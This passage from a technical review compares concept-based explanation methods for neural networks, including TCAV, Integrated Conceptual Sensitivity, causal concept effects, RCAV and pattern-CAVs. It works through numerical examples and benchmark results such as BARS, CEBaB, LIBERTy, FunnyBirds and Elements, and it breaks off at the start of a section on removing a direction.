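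Such scores have the largest variance possible. Schnoor and colleagues point out that a score between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 1/4, and that a score equally likely to be 0 or 1 reaches this limit. At a linear layer, a concept with no effect produces such a score, because all the images change sign together.

### Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity

Schrouff and colleagues proposed to replace the vote with a measure of size, Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS). It applies the idea behind integrated gradients to a CAV. The user chooses a baseline, meaning a set of activations that stands for "no information", such as those for a black image. ICS then follows a straight line from the baseline $a'$ to the activations $a$ of the real image:

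$$\mathrm{ICS}_C^k(a,a') = \big((a-a')\cdot v_C\big)\int_0^1 \nabla h_k\big(a'+t(a-a')\big)\cdot v_C\,dt.$$

The first factor is how far the activations move along the CAV between the baseline and the image. The integral is the average sensitivity along the path between them. Their product estimates how much of the change in the output is due to movement in the concept's direction. Schrouff and colleagues use the predicted probability as $h_k$ here, and average ICS over a class's images to get a global score.

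This calculation for the two-unit example uses the raw output for simplicity, a baseline of (0, 0) and a vertical green bar with activations (1, 1). In the orientation network, ICS is 1 × 5 = 5 for vertical and 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 for green. If the green CAV tilts to (−0.003, 1), its TCAV score falls from 1 to 0, but its ICS only changes from 0.01 to about −0.005, so ICS stays near zero for an irrelevant concept whichever way its CAV leans.

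Schrouff and colleagues found the same in the trained orientation network. ICS was close to 0 for colour, close to 0.5 for orientation in images of vertical bars, and close to −0.5 for orientation in images of horizontal bars. They computed model contrast scores for both BARS networks, using many CAVs fitted to resampled images. The table gives the medians. The neutral baseline is one for which the network gives each answer a probability of 50%.

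| Concept and layer | TCAV (ideal: 0.5) | ICS, black image | ICS, neutral baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation, first | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Orientation, second | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Orientation, third | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Colour, first | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Colour, second | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Colour, third | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

ICS clearly does better than TCAV on this test. None of the TCAV medians is near 0.5, and in five of the six rows the 95% interval runs from 0 to 1. The ICS contrasts are all positive, and none of their intervals goes below 0.27.

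On BAM, the results depend much more on the baseline. Schrouff and colleagues tested three objects and three scenes at the last layer of a ResNet-50. For one version of ICS, they obtained the baseline by moving the image's own activations a fixed distance backwards along the CAV, so ICS is the change in the output caused by that move. The median contrasts were between 0.73 and 0.92 with this baseline, between 0.15 and 0.21 with a black image, and between 0.03 and 0.06 with a neutral baseline. The lower contrasts still have the right sign, but evidently even a concept that the network was trained to recognise could have an ICS of 0.05. The first version also requires the user to choose the distance, and Schrouff and colleagues warn that a short move makes every concept look unimportant, while a long enough one makes every direction look relevant.

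The TCAV contrasts at the same layer had medians of 1 for birds and dogs, and close to 0 for backpacks and all three scenes. The contrasts of 1 may be less wrong than they look, because the ideal of 0.5 assumes that the irrelevant concept has no effect at all. A contrast of 1 requires dogs to score 0 in the scene network, which means that they lower its outputs. Yang and Kim's scene network was slightly more accurate without the pasted objects, which cover part of the scene. Since TCAV scores depend only on the direction of an effect and not its size, even a slight harmful effect can produce a score of 0.

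ICS also needs far more example images than TCAV users normally collect. When Schrouff and colleagues reduced the number of images used to fit each CAV on BARS from 30 times the layer's width to a tenth of the width, the contrast fell from 45% to 15%. For a layer with 512 units, that is a reduction from about 15,000 images to 51. The 30 pictures per concept that sufficed for Kim and colleagues are at the bottom of this range.

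This happens because many directions can separate a few images in a high-dimensional space, and most of them point some way off the true one. The error affects ICS twice, because the CAV appears in both of its factors. Schrouff and colleagues show that, for the last layer of a two-class network with a neutral baseline, ICS is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between the CAV and the output weights. If a concept's true direction lies along those weights, a CAV that is 55 degrees off will lose two thirds of its score, the same proportion as in the BARS experiment. A low ICS can therefore mean that the concept is unimportant or that the user had too few pictures of it. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the example images raised the contrast in most BAM layers when the baseline was a move along the CAV, but made little difference when the baseline was a black image.

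### The size of the reliance

Yang and Kim state that their design gives only relative importance. We know that dogs matter more to the object network than to the scene network, but not how much they matter to either. This matters because subtracting one score from the other removes any error they share. Suppose the correct scores are 0.8 and 0, and a method gives 1.0 and 0.2. The difference is the correct 0.8, but the method has still assigned importance to a concept that the second network ignores. The model contrast score was meant to expose false positives, but it misses any that are equally large in both models.

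Yang and Kim partly make up for this with a test inside a single network. They compare a saliency map's brightness on a pasted object with its brightness on the patch of scene that the object covers. In the scene network, the object should be darker than the patch. The plain gradient, the simplest saliency method, did well on this test although its model contrast was low, so the two tests measure different things. The single-network test can't be applied to TCAV, which scores a whole class rather than a region of an image.

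A difference between two networks can also arise by chance. Rahman and colleagues compared how TCAV ranked concepts in skin-image classifiers that had the same architecture but different random starting points. The average rank correlation was only 0.318, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Before attributing a difference to the labels, one would want to know how much two object networks, or two scene networks, differ from each other, but Yang and Kim's main comparison includes only one network of each kind.

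In BARS, an experimenter can redraw a red bar in green and leave every other pixel unchanged. The resulting change in the prediction gives an absolute measure of reliance on colour, not just a relative one, without requiring a second network.

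## Changing a concept in the input and measuring the effect on the prediction

In 2019 Goyal and colleagues proposed averaging the change in a network's output over many counterfactual pairs, such as red bars and the same bars redrawn in green. They called the result the causal concept effect, or CaCE. For a model $f$, images $I$ and a concept $C$ that is either present (1) or absent (0),

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\big].$$

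$do(C=1)$ means adding the concept to every image and changing nothing else, which is different from selecting the images that already contain it. Street photographs with bicycles often have cars in them too, so a bicycle classifier will usually have a higher output for photographs with cars, even if it does not use the cars. In that case, editing the cars out would not change its output, so the CaCE of cars would be zero.

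The invented numbers below are a network's outputs for "horizontal" on four counterfactual pairs.

| Picture | Drawn in red | Drawn in green | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal bar A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Horizontal bar B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Vertical bar C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Vertical bar D | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The CaCE of red is the average difference, 0.15. Suppose the original dataset had A and B only in red, and C and D only in green. Someone without the redrawn pictures could only compare the average for the red bars, 0.925, with the average for the green ones, 0.075. The difference of 0.85 is mostly due to orientation.

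An average can also hide an effect. If red lowered the output for C and D by 0.20 and 0.10 instead of raising it, the CaCE would be zero even though colour changed every prediction. Schrouff and colleagues avoided this problem when they measured an effect of 0.0011 for colour in their orientation network, because they averaged the absolute changes.

### Correlated concepts

Goyal and colleagues made colour and orientation correlate in the BARS dataset, so that 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red. With enough training data, the network still learned to ignore colour and made the same prediction for both pictures in a pair. Colour therefore had a CaCE of zero, but its TCAV score was 1.0, the highest possible.

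Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and orientation caused TCAV's error. If the examples for the red CAV came from the same dataset, nine out of ten red bars would be horizontal, so the CAV would reflect orientation as well as colour.

They then varied the strength of the correlation and did the same with photographs. In one dataset, they pasted a fixed object into pictures of bathrooms and showers. They chose two classes that are easy to confuse because the network ignored the object when the classes were more distinct. In another, they trained networks to classify celebrities' faces as male or female, and controlled how many of the women and men in the training set had blonde hair.

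Hair is harder to redraw than a bar, so Goyal and colleagues also tested VAE-CaCE, which estimates CaCE using generated images. It uses a conditional variational autoencoder. The encoder compresses an image into a short code, and the decoder generates an image from a code, a class label and a concept label. Dec-CaCE runs the decoder twice with the same random code and class label, once with the concept and once without, and compares the classifier's outputs for the two generated images. EncDec-CaCE encodes a real image, decodes it with the concept label flipped, and compares the classifier's outputs for the real and generated images.

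The table gives their results. The percentages are the shares of each class that had the concept. The uncorrected difference is the average output for unedited images with the concept minus the average for unedited images without it.

| Concept and shares | Effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | Uncorrected difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar: 60% horizontal, 40% vertical | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
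| Red bar: 99%, 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Red bar: 98%, 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Red bar: 99%, 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Object: 60% bathroom, 40% shower | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Object: 99%, 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Object: 95%, 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Object: 99%, 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
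| Blonde hair: 60% women, 40% men | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Blonde hair: 99%, 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Blonde hair: 98%, 2% | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Blonde hair: 95%, 5% | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Blonde hair: 99%, 50% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

Dec-CaCE's estimates were within about 0.06 of the true effect for the bars and the pasted objects. EncDec-CaCE's were up to 0.35 too low, possibly because it compares a real image with a generated one, so the autoencoder's reconstruction errors also affect the estimate.

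For blonde hair, the "effect" column is also an estimate. Goyal and colleagues changed the hair colour with StarGAN, another image generator, and then followed the same procedure as for EncDec-CaCE. The close match between the two columns shows that two generators give similar estimates, which is weaker evidence than a match with real edits.

On a fourth dataset, both estimates were accurate. Goyal and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that each digit had a typical colour, and measured the average change in probability over the ten classes. This average can be at most 0.2, when one probability falls from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1. As the colours became less distinctive, the true effect fell from 0.094 to 0.058, and both estimates stayed within 0.005 of it. The uncorrected difference and TCAV were about 1.6 to 2.3 times too high. Ordinary TCAV scores would not be on this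 scale, and Goyal and colleagues do not explain how they converted them.

The TCAV column is harder to interpret than the others because TCAV's neutral value is 0.5, not 0. A score of 0.76 for a colour with no effect is therefore too high by 0.26, not 0.76. It is fairer to compare the order of the scores. Within each dataset, networks with larger effects nearly always have higher TCAV scores, but the same is true of the uncorrected difference, which is not an acceptable measure of reliance. In these datasets, a stronger correlation usually made the network rely more on the concept, so a method that only detected the correlation would also get the order right.

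The network trained on 90% and 10% red bars had a TCAV score of 1.0 for colour, but changing the colour had zero effect on its prediction. The network trained on 98% and 2% had a slightly lower score, 0.96, and an effect of 0.47. At least for these two networks, TCAV reflected the correlation in the training data rather than how much the network relied on colour.

### The disagreement over balanced bars

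Goyal and colleagues found that TCAV is correct on balanced bars, which conflicts with the false positives that Schrouff and colleagues found in two of three layers. The data should be the same, since Goyal supplied the code that generates them.

The networks probably don't explain the difference. Both had three fully connected layers and ignored colour almost completely. Schrouff and colleagues used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step. Dropout could change how a layer encodes colour, but neither paper tests this.

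The choice of layer could explain it. Goyal and colleagues give a single result and don't name the layer, so they may have used one where TCAV happens to work, as it did in one of the three layers Schrouff and colleagues tested.

The tests also differed. Schrouff and colleagues fitted CAVs to 100 resampled sets of examples and compared their scores with those of CAVs fitted to shuffled concept labels. This can detect whether the sensitivities lean slightly but consistently in one direction. Goyal and colleagues mention no such comparison, and it isn't clear what they mean by an importance of zero. TCAV was right if they mean that colour failed a significance test. If they mean a TCAV score of 0, that was as wrong as a score of 1, and a single unstable CAV could easily have produced it.

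The later result is more convincing because it covers every layer and many CAVs. Even if the earlier result is right, it applies to few cases. In Goyal and colleagues' own table, a mild imbalance of 60% to 40% was enough to give colour a score of 0.76 in a network that did not use colour.

### Taking a finite step along the CAV

TCAV uses the slope of the output at one point. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, instead move the activations a fixed distance along the CAV and measure how much the prediction changes. In their method, called RCAV, the sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ for image $x$ is

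$$s_{C,k}(x)=p_k\big(f_l(x)+\alpha v_C\big)-p_k\big(f_l(x)\big),$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ as a function of layer $l$'s activations, $v_C$ is the CAV, and $\alpha$ is the length of the step. To score a whole class, RCAV takes the share of images for which $s$ is not negative and subtracts 0.5, so that 0 is neutral.

The two-unit zebra layer from earlier shows why a finite step can matter. Its output was $2a_1-\tfrac{1}{2}a_2^2$ and its CAV was (0.8, 0.6). For a photograph whose second activation is 1, the slope along the CAV is 1.0. A step of length 1 raises the output by 0.82, but a step of length 10 lowers it by 8 because the squared term outweighs the linear term. RCAV would use the probability instead of the raw output, but the principle is the same. The slope does not show this reversal, and RCAV detects it only if the user takes a long enough step.

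To find out whether RCAV's values are right for individual images, Pfau and colleagues built two datasets in which they could edit the concept:

- Textured Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothes with new surface patterns. In training, all T-shirts had spirals and all shirts had zigzags. To measure the true effect, Pfau and colleagues blended one pattern into the other, for example by making a spiral T-shirt 10% zigzag.
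- CAMELYON16 consists of microscope images of lymph nodes, some of them cancerous. Pfau and colleagues raised the contrast of the cancerous tissue in training, to imitate a difference between scanners. They then changed the contrast of test images by 3%, which is almost invisible, and recorded how the prediction moved.

For every pair of test images, they checked whether each method correctly identified the image with the larger effect. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. They also measured how well each method picked out the quarter of images with the largest effects, using the areas under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing) and the precision-recall curve (about 0.25 for guessing).

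| Measure | Fashion-MNIST: RCAV | Fashion-MNIST: TCAV | CAMELYON16: RCAV | CAMELYON16: TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the correct order | 64% | 53% | 92% | 45% |
| Area under ROC curve | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.27 |

The 45% understates TCAV's overall performance because it comes from one early layer, where TCAV did worst and RCAV did best. In the three later layers that Pfau and colleagues tested, TCAV ordered 68%, 69% and 70% of the pairs correctly, against 89%, 83% and 91% for RCAV. RCAV was still clearly better, but TCAV's sensitivities were not random in those layers.

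Pfau and colleagues' tests of the step length are evidence against their own conclusion that TCAV failed because a slope is a poor approximation even for small changes.

In the early layer where TCAV did worst, a step of 0.1 gave 81% correct pairs, a step of 1 gave 88%, a step of 10 gave 94% and a step of 100 gave 91%. For steps up to 10, the average change in probability grew in proportion to the step, as it would if the curve were nearly straight. A step of 0.1 almost measures the slope, yet it did far better than TCAV, which got 45% of pairs correct.

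A more likely reason is that RCAV measures a change in probability, as the ground truth does, while TCAV normally uses the gradient of the raw output. The same rise in the raw output changes the probability much more when the prediction is uncertain than when it is confident. If this is right, TCAV users could get much of RCAV's benefit by taking the gradient of the probability.

Another fair objection is that TCAV was designed to score classes, not single images. Pfau and colleagues accept that it is restricted to whole datasets. The two benchmarks are therefore a reason for caution about using the raw sensitivities to explain individual predictions, but they leave open whether the class scores were right.

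RCAV's 64% on Fashion-MNIST is not much better than guessing, and it came from the best layers. In most others, RCAV found nothing. Pfau and colleagues suggest that this is because no single direction can represent the textures. They subtracted each original image's activations from those of its edited version and calculated how well one direction could account for all the differences. By their measure, it accounted for 24% to 44% on Fashion-MNIST, depending on the layer, and 37% to 84% on CAMELYON16. This can't be the whole explanation, because in one layer the figure was lower for CAMELYON16 (37%) than for Fashion-MNIST (40%), yet RCAV still ordered 89% of the CAMELYON16 pairs correctly.

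### Rewritten restaurant reviews

For text classifiers, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to write the counterfactuals in *CEBaB*. The workers rewrote 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews, changing or removing a review's opinion of the food, service, ambience or noise while trying to keep everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people labelled the opinions in each text, and five rated it overall from one to five stars.

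Abraham and colleagues then trained language models to predict the star ratings. The true effect of a rewrite is how much it changes the model's probabilities for the five ratings, and an explanation method has to predict this change without seeing the rewritten review. The table gives the errors for BERT. The direction error is 0 if the predicted and true changes point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. The size error compares only their magnitudes, and the combined error is the ordinary distance between the two changes.

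| Method | Direction error | Size error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Matching: use another review with the desired opinions | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner: regression on the opinions in the review | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP: erase the concept from the activations | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Uncorrected difference | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| CausaLM: train a second model without the concept | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
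| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

Matching was meant as a simple baseline. It finds a real review by someone else with the opinions the rewritten review should have, and uses the model's prediction for that review. It had the lowest size error and was practically tied for the lowest direction error, although S-Learner had a lower combined error. TCAV's direction error was no better than guessing, at between 0.99 and 1.02 for all four language models, whether they predicted two, three or five categories.

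This is a serious failure, but the test put TCAV at a disadvantage. Abraham and colleagues used its raw sensitivities, one for each star rating, compressed to between −1 and 1. They fitted the CAV for food to separate reviews that express an opinion of the food, good or bad, from reviews that don't. TCAV therefore could not distinguish rewrites that made the food better from rewrites that made it worse. If it predicts the same change for both kinds of rewrite, and the true changes are opposite, the two direction errors must average exactly 1. A fairer test would use a CAV that separates praise from complaints.

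INLP was not given the direction of the rewrite either, but it did much better. It estimates the effect of removing the opinion, so the sign of the effect depends on the original review. Removing praise for the food should lower the rating, and removing criticism should raise it.

ConceptSHAP, which also used CAVs here, did slightly worse than chance at identifying the direction of the effect. TCAV's formula can't explain these errors, because ConceptSHAP instead measures how much each concept adds to what a model can predict from different combinations of concepts. It then divides the credit using Shapley values, a rule from game theory.

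### Texts generated from a known causal model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that human rewrites are only a rough guide to what would have changed if the concept had been different. They instead built three datasets from explicit causal models: personal statements from job applicants, interviews with nurses about workplace violence, and descriptions of symptoms. In the job dataset, equations determine how an applicant's gender affects education and work experience, and how these affect the applicant's quality. GPT-4o then writes a statement that fits all the values, following a template and a short invented biography.

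To make a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues change one concept, recalculate everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same template, biography and random values. GPT-4o always picks its most likely next word, so none of the difference between the two texts comes from chance. Each dataset has between 932 and 1,317 such pairs, and the texts average more than 300 words.

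Toker and colleagues also introduced a measure called order-faithfulness. To apply it to a whole model, they rank the concepts by their true effects and calculate the share of concept pairs that an explanation method puts in the same order. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Method | Workplace violence | Disease | Job applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned model | 0.857 | 0.877 | 0.783 |
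| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.772 | 0.476 | 0.599 |
| Erasing the concept from the activations (LEACE) | not tested | 0.619 | not tested |
| ConceptSHAP with CAVs | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.448 |

ConceptSHAP did slightly worse than a random ranking on all three datasets. Toker and colleagues could apply it to only three of their five models, but this doesn't explain the gap, because matching averages 0.92, 0.86 and 0.85 on the same three models. The results are weaker evidence about TCAV, because Toker and colleagues used its vectors but not its scores. Each dataset has only seven or eight concepts, so a single ranking can be fairly good or bad by chance.

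The best method was again a form of matching. It looks for existing texts that have the new value of the concept and are otherwise similar, as measured by the activations of a language model trained on the same task. Counterfactuals written by a language model did much worse, although they had been the best method on CEBaB in earlier work. Toker and colleagues argue that a method scores better on CEBaB if it imitates human editors, who make small changes to a text.

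One could make a similar complaint about *LIBERTy*. Matching draws on texts from the same causal model and GPT-4o prompts as the correct answers, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wrote the counterfactuals, had to guess how the concepts affect one another. A user with a real dataset may not have such suitable texts to match. Toker and colleagues also say that they chose the best of four prompts for Gemini, but in their table another prompt has lower error and higher order-faithfulness. The difference is too small to change the ranking.

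### What else changes with the concept

Goyal and colleagues' definition assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay the same. This is impossible for concepts that exclude each other, and often unclear for concepts that are causally related. If a job applicant had been a man instead of a woman, his education might have been different too. *LIBERTy* counts this difference as part of the effect of gender. Only replacing "she" with "he" measures a narrower effect. The narrower effect is right for testing whether a model responds to gender itself, and the broader one for finding out how men and women would fare under the model. If a model ignores gender but uses education, the narrower effect can be zero while the broader one is large.

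Removing a concept and replacing it are also different interventions, and they may have different effects. Deleting a patient's age shows whether the model uses that information at all, while changing it from 30 to 80 shows how the answer depends on it. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses both kinds of edit to test whether language models' explanations of their own answers are faithful. It removes and replaces concepts in questions about social bias, but only removes them from medical exam questions.

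Edits can have side effects even when a concept could change alone. One pair in *CEBaB* consists of "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The edit was supposed to remove the opinion of the ambience, but it reversed the opinion of the whole visit, and the rating rose from one star to five. In the benchmark, this change counts as the effect of leaving out the ambience. Such cases may be rare, since 99% of the edits achieved the intended label for the targeted aspect, but that label would not reveal this error. In 176 cases, two people made the same change to the same review, and most of the resulting ratings differed by no more than one star. However, one star is more than the average effect of improving the noise level from bad to good, which raised people's ratings by only 0.72 stars.

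Generated text can also leave out the concept that was supposed to change. When Toker and colleagues had people check their generated texts, the readers could find or infer all the specified values in the disease dataset but only 84.7% in the job dataset.

Edited images can also be unlike the images the network was trained on, as the photographs without captions were. Pfau and colleagues criticise pasting objects into images because it produces scenes such as a backpack floating in a bamboo forest. Image generators produce smoother results, but they learn the correlations in their training data. Goyal and colleagues warn that an autoencoder used to add a bicycle might add a car as well, which would bring back the confounding that CaCE was meant to remove.

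They suggest two checks for a generator. Changing the class itself should have a large effect on the prediction, and changing a meaningless label, assigned to images at random, should have none. For the coloured digits, changing the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a possible 0.2, and changing the random label had an effect of 0.003. A generator that fails either check is probably unreliable, but one that passes may still change two related concepts together.

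RCAV moves the activations instead of editing the image, but there may be no image that produces the new activations, or the image that does may not show the intended change. Schrouff and colleagues moved activations along a CAV until the concept classifier gave the opposite answer, then searched for an image that would produce the new activations. They found images that looked identical to the originals, and the model's prediction did not change either. A CAV can therefore separate the examples of a concept perfectly and still point in a different direction from the one the activations move in when the concept changes.

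## Synthetic images and watermarks with a computable concept direction

If a CAV points in the wrong direction, every score computed from it is suspect. Researchers can check the direction when they can produce the same image with and without the concept. They run both versions through the network and subtract the activations without the concept from those with it. The difference is how the concept changes the activations for that image, and they treat it as the true direction. They then compare it with the CAV by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

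### A good detector that points the wrong way

Suppose a layer has two units, and three images of increasing brightness have activations (1, 1), (3, 3) and (5, 5). A watermark raises the first unit's activation by 2, so the watermarked copies have activations (3, 1), (5, 3) and (7, 5). Subtracting each original from its copy gives (2, 0). The watermark's true direction, scaled to length 1, is therefore (1, 0).

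A linear classifier finds a different vector. The first unit can't separate the two sets by itself, because its values are 1, 3 and 5 without the watermark and 3, 5 and 7 with it. But the first unit minus the second is 0 for every original and 2 for every copy. The boundary with the widest margin therefore gives the CAV (0.71, −0.71), and its cosine similarity with the true direction is

$$(1,0)\cdot(0.71,-0.71)=0.71,$$

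which is an angle of 45 degrees. The negative weight on the second unit has nothing to do with the watermark. It is there to cancel out brightness.

This error can reverse a TCAV score. If the class output is $h=a_1+2a_2$, the watermark raises it by 2. The sensitivity along the true direction is 1, which gives a score of 1. The sensitivity along the classifier's CAV is −0.71, which gives a score of 0.

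Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) proposed the pattern-CAV in *Navigating Neural Space* to avoid such errors. For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern-CAV is the same difference of averages that Visual-TCAV uses. In the example, the averages are (5, 3) and (3, 3), and their difference has exactly the right direction.

### The FunnyBirds test

Pahde and colleagues tested both kinds of CAV on FunnyBirds, a program that draws artificial birds from separate parts. They defined each of ten classes by a single part: one of four yellow beaks, or one of six wing types (two shapes, each in red, green or blue). All other parts varied at random, so a network that classifies these birds accurately has to use the defining parts, except perhaps for one class it could recognise by elimination. They generated 500 training images and 100 test images per class, and trained three standard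 image classifiers, VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0.

To find the true direction for a bird, they redrew it with its defining part replaced, for example with the third yellow beak instead of the first, and subtracted one image's activations from the other's. This gives the direction from one beak to another, so a different replacement would give a somewhat different "true" direction.

They also planted signals in two sets of medical images. They printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanomas in a collection of skin photographs and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one of five age groups. In these datasets, the two images in each pair differ only in the timestamp or the brightness.

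In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, the pattern-CAV was closer to the true direction than the CAV from a support vector machine, the most common type of classifier for this purpose. As in the watermark example, the classifier's CAV was better at separating images with the concept from those without it. Rescaling the activations first brought the classifier CAVs closer to the true direction, but the pattern-CAVs were still closer. The paper gives the similarities to the true direction only as plots.

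This result is partly arithmetic, because the average of many differences equals the difference of the averages. A pattern-CAV therefore directly estimates the average true direction as long as the two sets of images are otherwise alike. The experiment is still useful because it shows that classifier weights deviate from that direction in trained networks, but it tested pattern-CAVs under nearly ideal conditions.

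Pahde and colleagues next computed a TCAV score for each class and its defining part, using the last convolutional layer. They measured the score's distance from the neutral value of 0.5, so the best possible result was the maximum distance, 0.5. Pattern-CAVs reached this maximum for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while CAVs from four types of linear classifier scored lower. For ResNet18, every type of CAV reached the maximum.

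The ResNet18 result is probably uninformative. Nicolson and colleagues left out the last convolutional layer of a similar network because only linear steps follow it. At such a layer, even a random vector has a TCAV score of 0 or 1, which counts as a perfect result here.

The measure is also lenient because it ignores the sign of the effect. A score of 0 counts as perfect even though it would mean that a bird's defining part lowers the output for its own class. The test includes only parts that the network needs, so a method that gave every concept an extreme score would pass. The results for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 are evidence that pattern-CAVs reduce false negatives, but the test can't measure whether they also reduce false positives.

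The paper includes a negative control, a two-dimensional simulation in which the concept has no effect on the output. The sensitivity along the classifier's CAV depended on the direction of the noise, while the sensitivity along the pattern-CAV stayed at 0. Pahde and colleagues equate a sensitivity of 0 with a TCAV score of 0.5. In a trained network, however, the sensitivity would be close to 0 but not exactly 0, and in the BARS experiments TCAV often turned such values into scores of 0 or 1.

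### When the averages mislead

A pattern-CAV points in the wrong direction when the concept images also differ from the rest in another way. Suppose that red adds (1, 0) to a layer's activations and a horizontal bar adds (0, 1), and that 90% of red bars but only 10% of green bars are horizontal. The average activations are (1, 0.9) for red and (0, 0.1) for green, so the pattern-CAV points along (1, 0.8), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.78 with the true direction of red. The widest-margin classifier gets the direction exactly right here, because colour alone separates the bars perfectly.

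A shortcut is always correlated with the class, so a vector computed for it from images of more than one class will combine the shortcut with the features that really define the class. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, therefore recommend computing the vector from images of a single class.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, showed with simulated activations that concepts that exclude each other cause a similar error. They chose three concept directions and two noise directions in an eight-dimensional space, and generated image patches that each contained one concept. They then estimated each concept's direction with the general formula behind pattern-CAVs, which measures how the activations vary with the strength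 of a concept. The estimates were inaccurate even with the exact strengths, because a patch with a high value for one concept had low values for the others. When they used only the patches that contained the concept, the estimates matched the true directions.

Doumanoglou and colleagues also developed a method that looks for concept directions without labels, and it recovered all three. However, they generated the data according to the method's assumptions, which weakens this evidence.

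In real networks they had no true directions to compare with, so they altered images step by step to strengthen a concept detector's response and recorded the direction in which the activations moved. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of their vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this direction. That is far better than chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but a threshold of 0.7 still allows angles of up to about 45 degrees, as large as the error that reversed the score in the watermark example.

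### The Elements dataset

Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a dataset in which they control everything in the image. Each image contains four simple objects. The user can set each object's colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position, and can also shift the texture slightly. The standard version has six colours, five shapes and three textures.

Each combination of two or three concepts, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", is a class, and an image belongs to every class for which it contains a matching object. The definition of a class therefore gives the concepts that should matter to it. A small convolutional network reached 99.98% accuracy on new images, so it had evidently learned to distinguish the combinations.

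The program could also supply true directions by redrawing a picture with one property changed. Nicolson and colleagues instead fitted CAVs in the usual way and compared the TCAV scores with the class definitions. When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common, the scores for "striped triangles" matched the definition, as only stripes and triangles had high scores in several layers.

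They then changed the training data so that only triangles could be red. Red now had a high score for "striped triangles" as well. The CAVs for red and triangle also became slightly similar. In a third version, where all triangles were red and nothing else was, the red and triangle CAVs were nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

Nicolson and colleagues consider the high score for red misleading. They think the network probably did not use colour, because it made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. But using red as extra evidence for the class would not have caused any mistakes either, because every object in this dataset that is both striped and red is a striped triangle. To settle the question, one could draw red striped squares and see whether the network classifies them as striped triangles. Until then, the score may be a false positive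 caused by entanglement, or it may correctly show that the network uses red as a redundant cue.

A test of position gave a clearer result. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs fitted to stripes or triangles on the left had high scores. CAVs for the same concepts on the right often did not differ significantly from random CAVs, so TCAV mostly passed this negative control.

The scores were less consistent across layers. For "solid red squares", the cross shape had a positive effect in one layer and a negative effect in the next, although the CAV classifiers were over 93% accurate in both. Nicolson and colleagues examined 690 concept-class pairs in a simpler version of Elements. For 158 of them, the sign of the effect in at least a quarter of the layers differed from its sign in the rest.

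They also proved that vectors in two layers can rarely be equivalent. For a step $u$ in one layer always to have the same effect as a step $v$ in a later one, the function $f$ between the layers must satisfy

$$f(a+u)=f(a)+v$$

for all activations $a$. This holds if $f$ is linear, or linear plus a part that repeats with period $u$, which is unlikely in a trained network. It fails for the common step that replaces negative values with 0. Raising a unit by 2 takes it from 3 to 5, and the next layer receives the full increase. If the unit starts at −1, it rises to 1, and the next layer receives an increase of only 1.

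A concept can therefore have one fixed direction in an early layer but a different direction for each image in a later layer, where no single CAV can match them all. If a watermark moves half the images along (1, 0) and the other half along (0, 1), a single CAV can have an average cosine similarity of at most 0.71 with these directions.

### Removing a direction

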